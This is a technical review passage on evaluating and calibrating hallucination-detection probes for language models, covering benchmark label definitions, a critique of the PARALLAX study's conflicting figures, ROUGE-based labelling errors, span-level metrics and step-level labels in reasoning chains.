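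Quantizing a model can change how far a probe's results can be trusted, even if the probe's error rates stay the same. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invent software packages in shell commands. For one model with 0.5 billion parameters, 8-bit compression raised the rate on one dataset from 40.6% to 43.0%. On another dataset, 4-bit compression raised it from 53.6% to 98.8%. If a detector caught 90% of invented packages and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones both before and after the 4-bit compression, the share of invented packages among those it passed would rise from 11% to 90%.

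After an update, a team can work through these checks in order:

1. Collect new answers to a fixed set of questions and label a sample, with at least 100 correct answers and as many hallucinations as the budget allows.
2. Measure the new hallucination rate, and work out from it how many of the passed answers are wrong.
3. Score the sample with the frozen probe. If the AUROC has held, reset the threshold on the correct answers.
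4. If the AUROC has fallen, try the label-free realignment and measure again on the same sample.
5. If that fails, or if the new model has a different architecture, train a new probe and choose its layer again.

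## Do larger benchmarks measure hallucination?

A larger labelled set makes a threshold more stable but does not change what the labels mean. A positive label in TriviaQA means that the model got a quiz question wrong, while in most of HaluEval it means that ChatGPT wrote a false answer because researchers asked for one. A threshold tuned on either set will work in deployment only if the mistakes the model makes there get scores similar to those of the set's positive examples.

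### What a positive label means

Researchers tune detectors on fact questions, reasoning problems, and sets made specifically for studying hallucination.

| Benchmark | Size | Who writes the answers | What a positive label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions | The benchmark supplies true and false answers; some studies use the model's own | The answer is false, often a common misconception |
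| TriviaQA | about 95,000 questions | The model under test | The answer does not match the reference |
| PopQA | about 14,000 questions | The model under test | The answer does not match the reference |
| MATH | 12,500 competition problems | The model under test | The final answer is wrong, or a step contains an error |
| GPQA | 448 graduate-level science questions | The model under test | The final answer is wrong, or a step contains an error |
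| HaluEval | 35,000 examples | ChatGPT | In most examples, ChatGPT wrote the answer to be false |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers | Six language models | A person marked a passage that the source contradicts or does not support |
| HaluBench | about 15,000 examples | Mixed, taken from older datasets | The source does not support the answer |

TriviaQA and PopQA supply only a question and a reference answer, so the label depends on how researchers compare the model's answer with the reference. An answer labeled a hallucination may be an invented name, a near miss or a refusal. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, while Luo and colleagues leave them out.

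On RAGTruth, a true statement can be labeled a hallucination if the supplied document does not mention it. The annotators classified each marked passage as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. A detector tuned on RAGTruth has to identify whether an answer follows from a document, rather than whether the model knows a fact, as on TriviaQA.

Belikova and Rykov's October 2026 survey, *Mycelium*, also classifies benchmarks by where the errors come from. RAGTruth is natural because the models made its errors while doing the task. PsiloQA is semi-natural because the models made genuine errors after its creators withheld the passage needed to answer each question. HaluEval is synthetic, meaning its errors were produced deliberately. Synthetic sets make it easy to balance the labels and cover chosen kinds of error, but a detector may learn to recognize how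 the errors were made. Belikova and Rykov conclude that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, but they did not run detectors across benchmarks to measure how much the benchmark matters.

### PARALLAX and the text-only control

The largest test is *PARALLAX*, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu published in May 2026. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. All 22 methods ran on Llama-3.3-70B, but the other 11 models were tested with only four methods on two datasets. The samples were about 500 answers for most datasets and 1,634 for TruthfulQA.

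Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set called MedHallu and a set of legal questions as teacher-forced, meaning that the model reads answers the benchmark supplies instead of writing its own. They classify RAGTruth and HaluBench as live-generated.

The control, TxtEmb, uses no internal signals. It represents each answer as word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measures the cosine similarity between two answers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.98. If a detector does no better than this, its score is not evidence that its internal signals add information beyond the wording.

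These are some of the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu propose, is a logistic regression on the changes in the hidden state between four upper layers. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's probe, here a logistic regression on one layer.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
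| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI (probe on several answers) | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TxtEmb (text only) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | none | 0.77 |

The most direct evidence is a second run on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not describe how they labelled the new answers. Poor labels would also lower the score, but labelling errors would have to be very common to cause the whole drop on their own.

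The control is harder to interpret because its printed formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, giving one number for the pair, which cannot rank one answer above the other. The control must have scored the answers separately, but the paper does not explain how. If it compared each answer with the reference, it used information that no detector has in practice. A classifier trained only on the answers' text would be a fairer control.

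On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, with individual results between 0.77 and 0.94. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged 0.67 and SAPLMA 0.71. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that, of the detectors they tested, only supervised probes on upper layers are reliable.

However, HaluBench may be a weaker test than it appears. The control scored 0.77 on it, so wording partly predicts the label. HaluBench also includes examples from HaluEval, which means many of its false answers are not mistakes a model made naturally.

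### Transfer between the six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
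| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

The 30 cross-dataset results average 0.504, which is about chance. Only the transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench scores above 0.61. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present it as transfer between datasets of the same type, but they classify HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as live-generated. Examples shared by the two datasets are a simpler explanation for the high score.

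The table is not solid evidence about any one pair of training and test datasets. The TruthfulQA and HaluBench rows agree to within 0.001 in four of the six columns, which would rarely happen with two separately trained probes. Even when the training and test data come from the same dataset, all six AUROCs are lower than in the main table.

### Where PARALLAX disagrees with itself

Several of the paper's figures conflict:

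| Result | Main table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| TxtEmb on HaluBench | 0.77 | about 0.50 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| A probe trained on corrupted answers, on HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The first conflict matters most. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark on which no method significantly beats chance, but their paper also reports 0.78 for the method that measures how much hidden states vary over ten answers. A detector that scored answers at random would typically land within 0.06 of 0.5 on a test set of 100 answers, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. The paper elsewhere gives 0.57 as the best result on RAGTruth, so 0.78 may be a misprint. If it is correct, the claim that RAGTruth is unsolved is wrong.

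Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a confidence interval of 0.889 to 0.938 for DRIFT's score of 0.915 on HaluBench, which is about the width that testing on all 500 answers would give. But they describe holding out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would leave 100 answers and an interval of about 0.06 either side of the score. They may have combined the test parts of a cross-validation, or some of the answers they scored may have been training data.

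Given these problems, the fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is the paper's strongest result, because a second run produced it and it doesn't depend on the control. The problems also make the exact figures a poor basis for ranking detectors.

### Why the RAGTruth scores differ

In the Samsung study, Dubanowska and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.80 for the same kind of detector on RAGTruth. The uneven task mix described earlier explains much of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it probably leaves out the data-to-text answers that make the labels easy to guess. The Samsung results for the separate tasks are closer to theirs:

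| Detector, on Llama-2-7B's answers | All three tasks | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.618 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.596 |

SAPLMA's scores of 0.57 to 0.60 are still above the 0.46 in *PARALLAX*, and logistic regression scores higher than SAPLMA. One possible reason is that the Samsung probes read text written by the same model, while Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of RAGTruth's answers. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) deliberately tests detectors for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on each model's own answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes a weak result for the detector ReDeEP to such a mismatch. But the entity and RAGTruth studies in the previous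 section found that detection works nearly as well when a different model reads the text, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The amount of training data could also matter. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 400 RAGTruth answers for training, and DRIFT takes 49,164 input numbers on Llama-3.3-70B. RAGTruth contains about 2,500 training answers per model if the six models contributed equally. Running the *PARALLAX* probes on Llama-2-7B's own answers, with 400 and then 2,500 training examples, would distinguish between these explanations.

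### More realistic false statements

Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in a random value, producing sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In May 2025, Servedio and colleagues tested SAPLMA on false statements that are plausible according to the model's own probabilities. For each true statement, they tried every other value in the table and measured each resulting sentence's perplexity under the model. They dropped the fact if the true version was not among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, since the model probably did not know it. For the remaining facts, they drew a false version from candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one.

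This made the task harder, but the probe still worked. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy at layer 16 averaged about 83% over five topics on the original statements. A probe trained on the original statements averaged 74% on the new ones, and training on the new statements raised this to 77%. On the animals topic, the probe trained on the original statements fell from 79% to 58%.

Next, Servedio and colleagues used the models' own answers. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites and tested on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 56% to 59% for Llama-2-7B and 56% to 58% for OPT-6.7b, depending on the layer. Tuning the threshold did not help consistently, whereas it did on the sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote for Azaria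 and Mitchell.

The choice of questions explains part of the gap between this result and the AUROCs of about 0.84 that Park and colleagues reported on TriviaQA. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong. A detector can separate those answers perfectly just by identifying the harder question. If the model instead gets five of ten answers right on each question, difficulty provides no information, and the detector must tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Servedio and colleagues tested almost only this ability. A deployed detector faces questions of every difficulty, so 59% is too pessimistic as a forecast of its accuracy. The 0.84 is little evidence of how well it can choose between two answers to one question.

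### Labels based on word overlap

Automatic labels often come from ROUGE-L, an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if its score is below 0.3.

If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the longest shared sequence is one word. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29, so the rule marks a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "14 March 1879" and the model replies "15 March 1879", F1 is 0.67, so the rule marks a wrong answer as correct.

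*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE labels with those of a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini. Three people checked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers. Each method found 95.7% of the wrong answers, but only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 73.6% for the judge. Both precisions are probably lower than they would be on a random sample, because the 200 answers deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed.

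The choice of labels changed the AUROCs of existing detectors, averaged here over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, ROUGE | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore (hidden states) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank (hidden states) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
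| LogDet (hidden states) | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

On both models, a hidden-state method ranked first with ROUGE labels, while semantic entropy ranked first with the judge's labels. The paper's headline drop of 45.9% is for perplexity on Mistral-7B, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is calculated from the lower figure, and the drop is 31% when calculated from the higher one.

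Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE gives long answers lower scores, so a detector whose score rises with length agrees with the labels whether or not it detects errors. Simple statistics of answer length rivalled or beat semantic entropy. Showing the model five example answers brought its replies closer to the reference format and cut the gap for effective rank on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.127 to 0.029.

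Label errors that have nothing to do with the detector's score have the opposite effect. If half the answers are hallucinations and a share e of each group has the wrong label, a detector with a true AUROC of A will measure

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − 2e).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will score 0.82, and even a perfect detector will score only 0.90. Label noise can therefore make a good detector look poor, which may be why Mittal and Mittal found AUROCs near chance on TruthfulQA.

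Labeling answers with ROUGE also affects thresholds. The answers labeled correct, which are used to set a conformal threshold, are mostly short, so the guaranteed false-positive rate does not extend to long correct answers.

### Marking the wrong part of an answer

Some benchmarks label passages within an answer, so evaluators must also choose how to score partial matches. If an annotator marks "died in 1974" and a detector flags only "1974", a metric that requires identical boundaries gives 0. F1 over characters gives 0.50 because the detector found four of the twelve marked characters and flagged nothing else. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives 1.0 because the flagged text lies inside the marked text.

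They measured how much this matters on 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a set in which about 11 people marked each answer. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them first with the characters that most of the others had marked, then with every character that anyone else had marked.

| Metric | Compared with the majority | Compared with anyone's marks |
|---|---|---|
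| Identical boundaries, F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Characters, F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

A person scored only 0.653 on the character measure, so a detector with that score may be about as good as another annotator. The metric also affects the threshold. Marking a single character in each passage earns a perfect Span Coverage F1 while covering 3.1% of the marked text. A token threshold tuned on that metric could therefore be very high, and the same detector would need a lower one for character F1.

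### From wrong answers to wrong steps

MATH and GPQA provide correct final answers but no labels for a model's reasoning, so Min and colleagues used the averaged GPT-5 and o3 labels described earlier for 500 MATH problems and for GPQA. Against the combined labels on the MATH problems, GPT-5 alone had an F1 of 86.7 and o3 alone had 82.0, even though each model's labels made up half of the average. Their best detector's F1 was 64.6, which is 17.4 points below o3 alone and 35.4 points below a perfect score.

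*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, January 2026) gives each sentence of reasoning two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces an error. The prefix label records whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong and not recovered. In the earlier pencil example, both labels are positive for the sentence with the wrong multiplication. The subtraction adds no new error, so its step label is negative, but its prefix label stays positive. If the model then corrected three times twelve to 36, the prefix label would become negative again. Alvarez and Baheri's labels would not allow that recovery.

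The data contain more than 200,000 steps from three models, on questions that need several facts or several stages of reasoning, not on MATH or GPQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first judged each final answer, then labelled the steps knowing the verdict. Lu and colleagues required the last prefix label to match that verdict and discarded chains that broke their rules. This filtering removed about 900 of the 3,400 Llama samples. People who checked 5% of the remaining data agreed with more than 96% of the labels, but they didn't check the discarded chains, which may have been the hardest to judge.

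One set of texts thus has three hallucination rates:

| Model | Final answers | Prefixes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 50.7% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 48.3% | 27.6% | 13.7% |

There is no reason to expect a threshold tuned for one column to suit another, because the base rates differ and the labels measure different things. Performance can also differ: the prefix probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.873 over all prefixes but 0.727 on final answers. It classified 78.0% of the final answers correctly, while flagging every answer would have been correct about 73% of the time.

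Even within one column, a single threshold gives different results as the reasoning proceeds. Lu and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to the step probes for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes caught 31% to 34% of the wrong steps in the first third of the reasoning and more than 80% in the last third. Precision stayed near 75%, while accuracy fell from about 89% to 74%.

These figures imply that about 14% of early steps and 55% of late steps were wrong. They also imply that the probes wrongly flagged about 2% of correct early steps and about 33% of correct late steps. To keep the false-positive rate steady, a user would therefore need a lower threshold for early steps than for late ones, and labelled steps from each stage to set the thresholds.

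Flagging a whole answer whenever one step exceeds the threshold makes the false alarm rate higher per answer than per step. If each correct step had a 2% chance of a false flag and the steps were independent, a fully correct chain of 23 steps, the average length for Llama-3.1-8B, would be flagged 37% of the time. Calibrating on the highest step score in each correct chain, as described earlier for robot control, avoids this, but then each chain provides only one calibration example, however many steps it contains.

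### Larger sets or the model's own answers?

One response is to calibrate on larger sets. Thousands of labelled answers cover more topics, make comparisons between layers less subject to chance, and give a more precise false-positive rate. The other response is to calibrate on a smaller set of the model's own answers to the questions it will face, because the larger sets precisely measure something other than hallucination.

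A small mismatch between benchmark answers and the model's own answers can cancel the advantage of a larger benchmark. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve and the user wants a 10% false-positive rate. A conformal threshold set on 5,000 correct benchmark answers would typically come within about 0.4 percentage points of that rate on the benchmark itself. If the model's own correct answers score 0.3 standard deviations higher, the false-positive rate on those answers is about 16%. A threshold set on 100 of the model's own correct answers typically misses the target by about three points. The benchmark threshold misses by the same amount when the shift is about 0.16 standard deviations, and by more when the shift is larger.

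None of the studies in this section measured that shift directly. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval suggests it can be large. So does the pilot by Lee and colleagues, in which the direction learned from supplied answers ranked a model's own answers no better than chance. It is therefore safer to set a threshold using a hundred or more of the model's own correct answers.

It is less clear whether to train the probe on a small set of the model's own answers or on a large benchmark. Some results suggest that size matters little. *PARALLAX* reports that DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best TruthfulQA scores with 250 labelled answers. But the model's own answers also need reliable labels, and a small set labelled by word overlap could be worse than a large one that people checked. Large sets are still useful for comparing detectors whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths, as long as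 a model wrote the answers itself.

An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would collect 3,000 of one model's answers to the questions of a real application, have people label them, and keep 2,000 for testing. They would compare three detectors on that test set:

- one trained and calibrated on 5,000 supplied answers from a benchmark
- one trained and calibrated on 250 of the model's own answers
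- one trained on the benchmark, with its threshold reset on 100 of the model's own correct answers.

For each, they would report the AUROC and the gap between the target and actual false-positive rates, alongside the same figures for a classifier trained only on the answers' text. Repeating the comparison with ROUGE labels would show how much the results depend on the labelling method.

If the benchmark-trained detector with the reset threshold matched the one trained on users' own answers, large benchmarks would be good enough for training, and users would need local labels only to set the threshold. If its AUROC was clearly lower, the probe would have learned the wrong signal from the benchmark, and users would need their own answers for training too. If the benchmark-trained detector met its false-positive target before the reset, the mismatch would be small, and the larger set would be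 the better choice for both training and setting the threshold.
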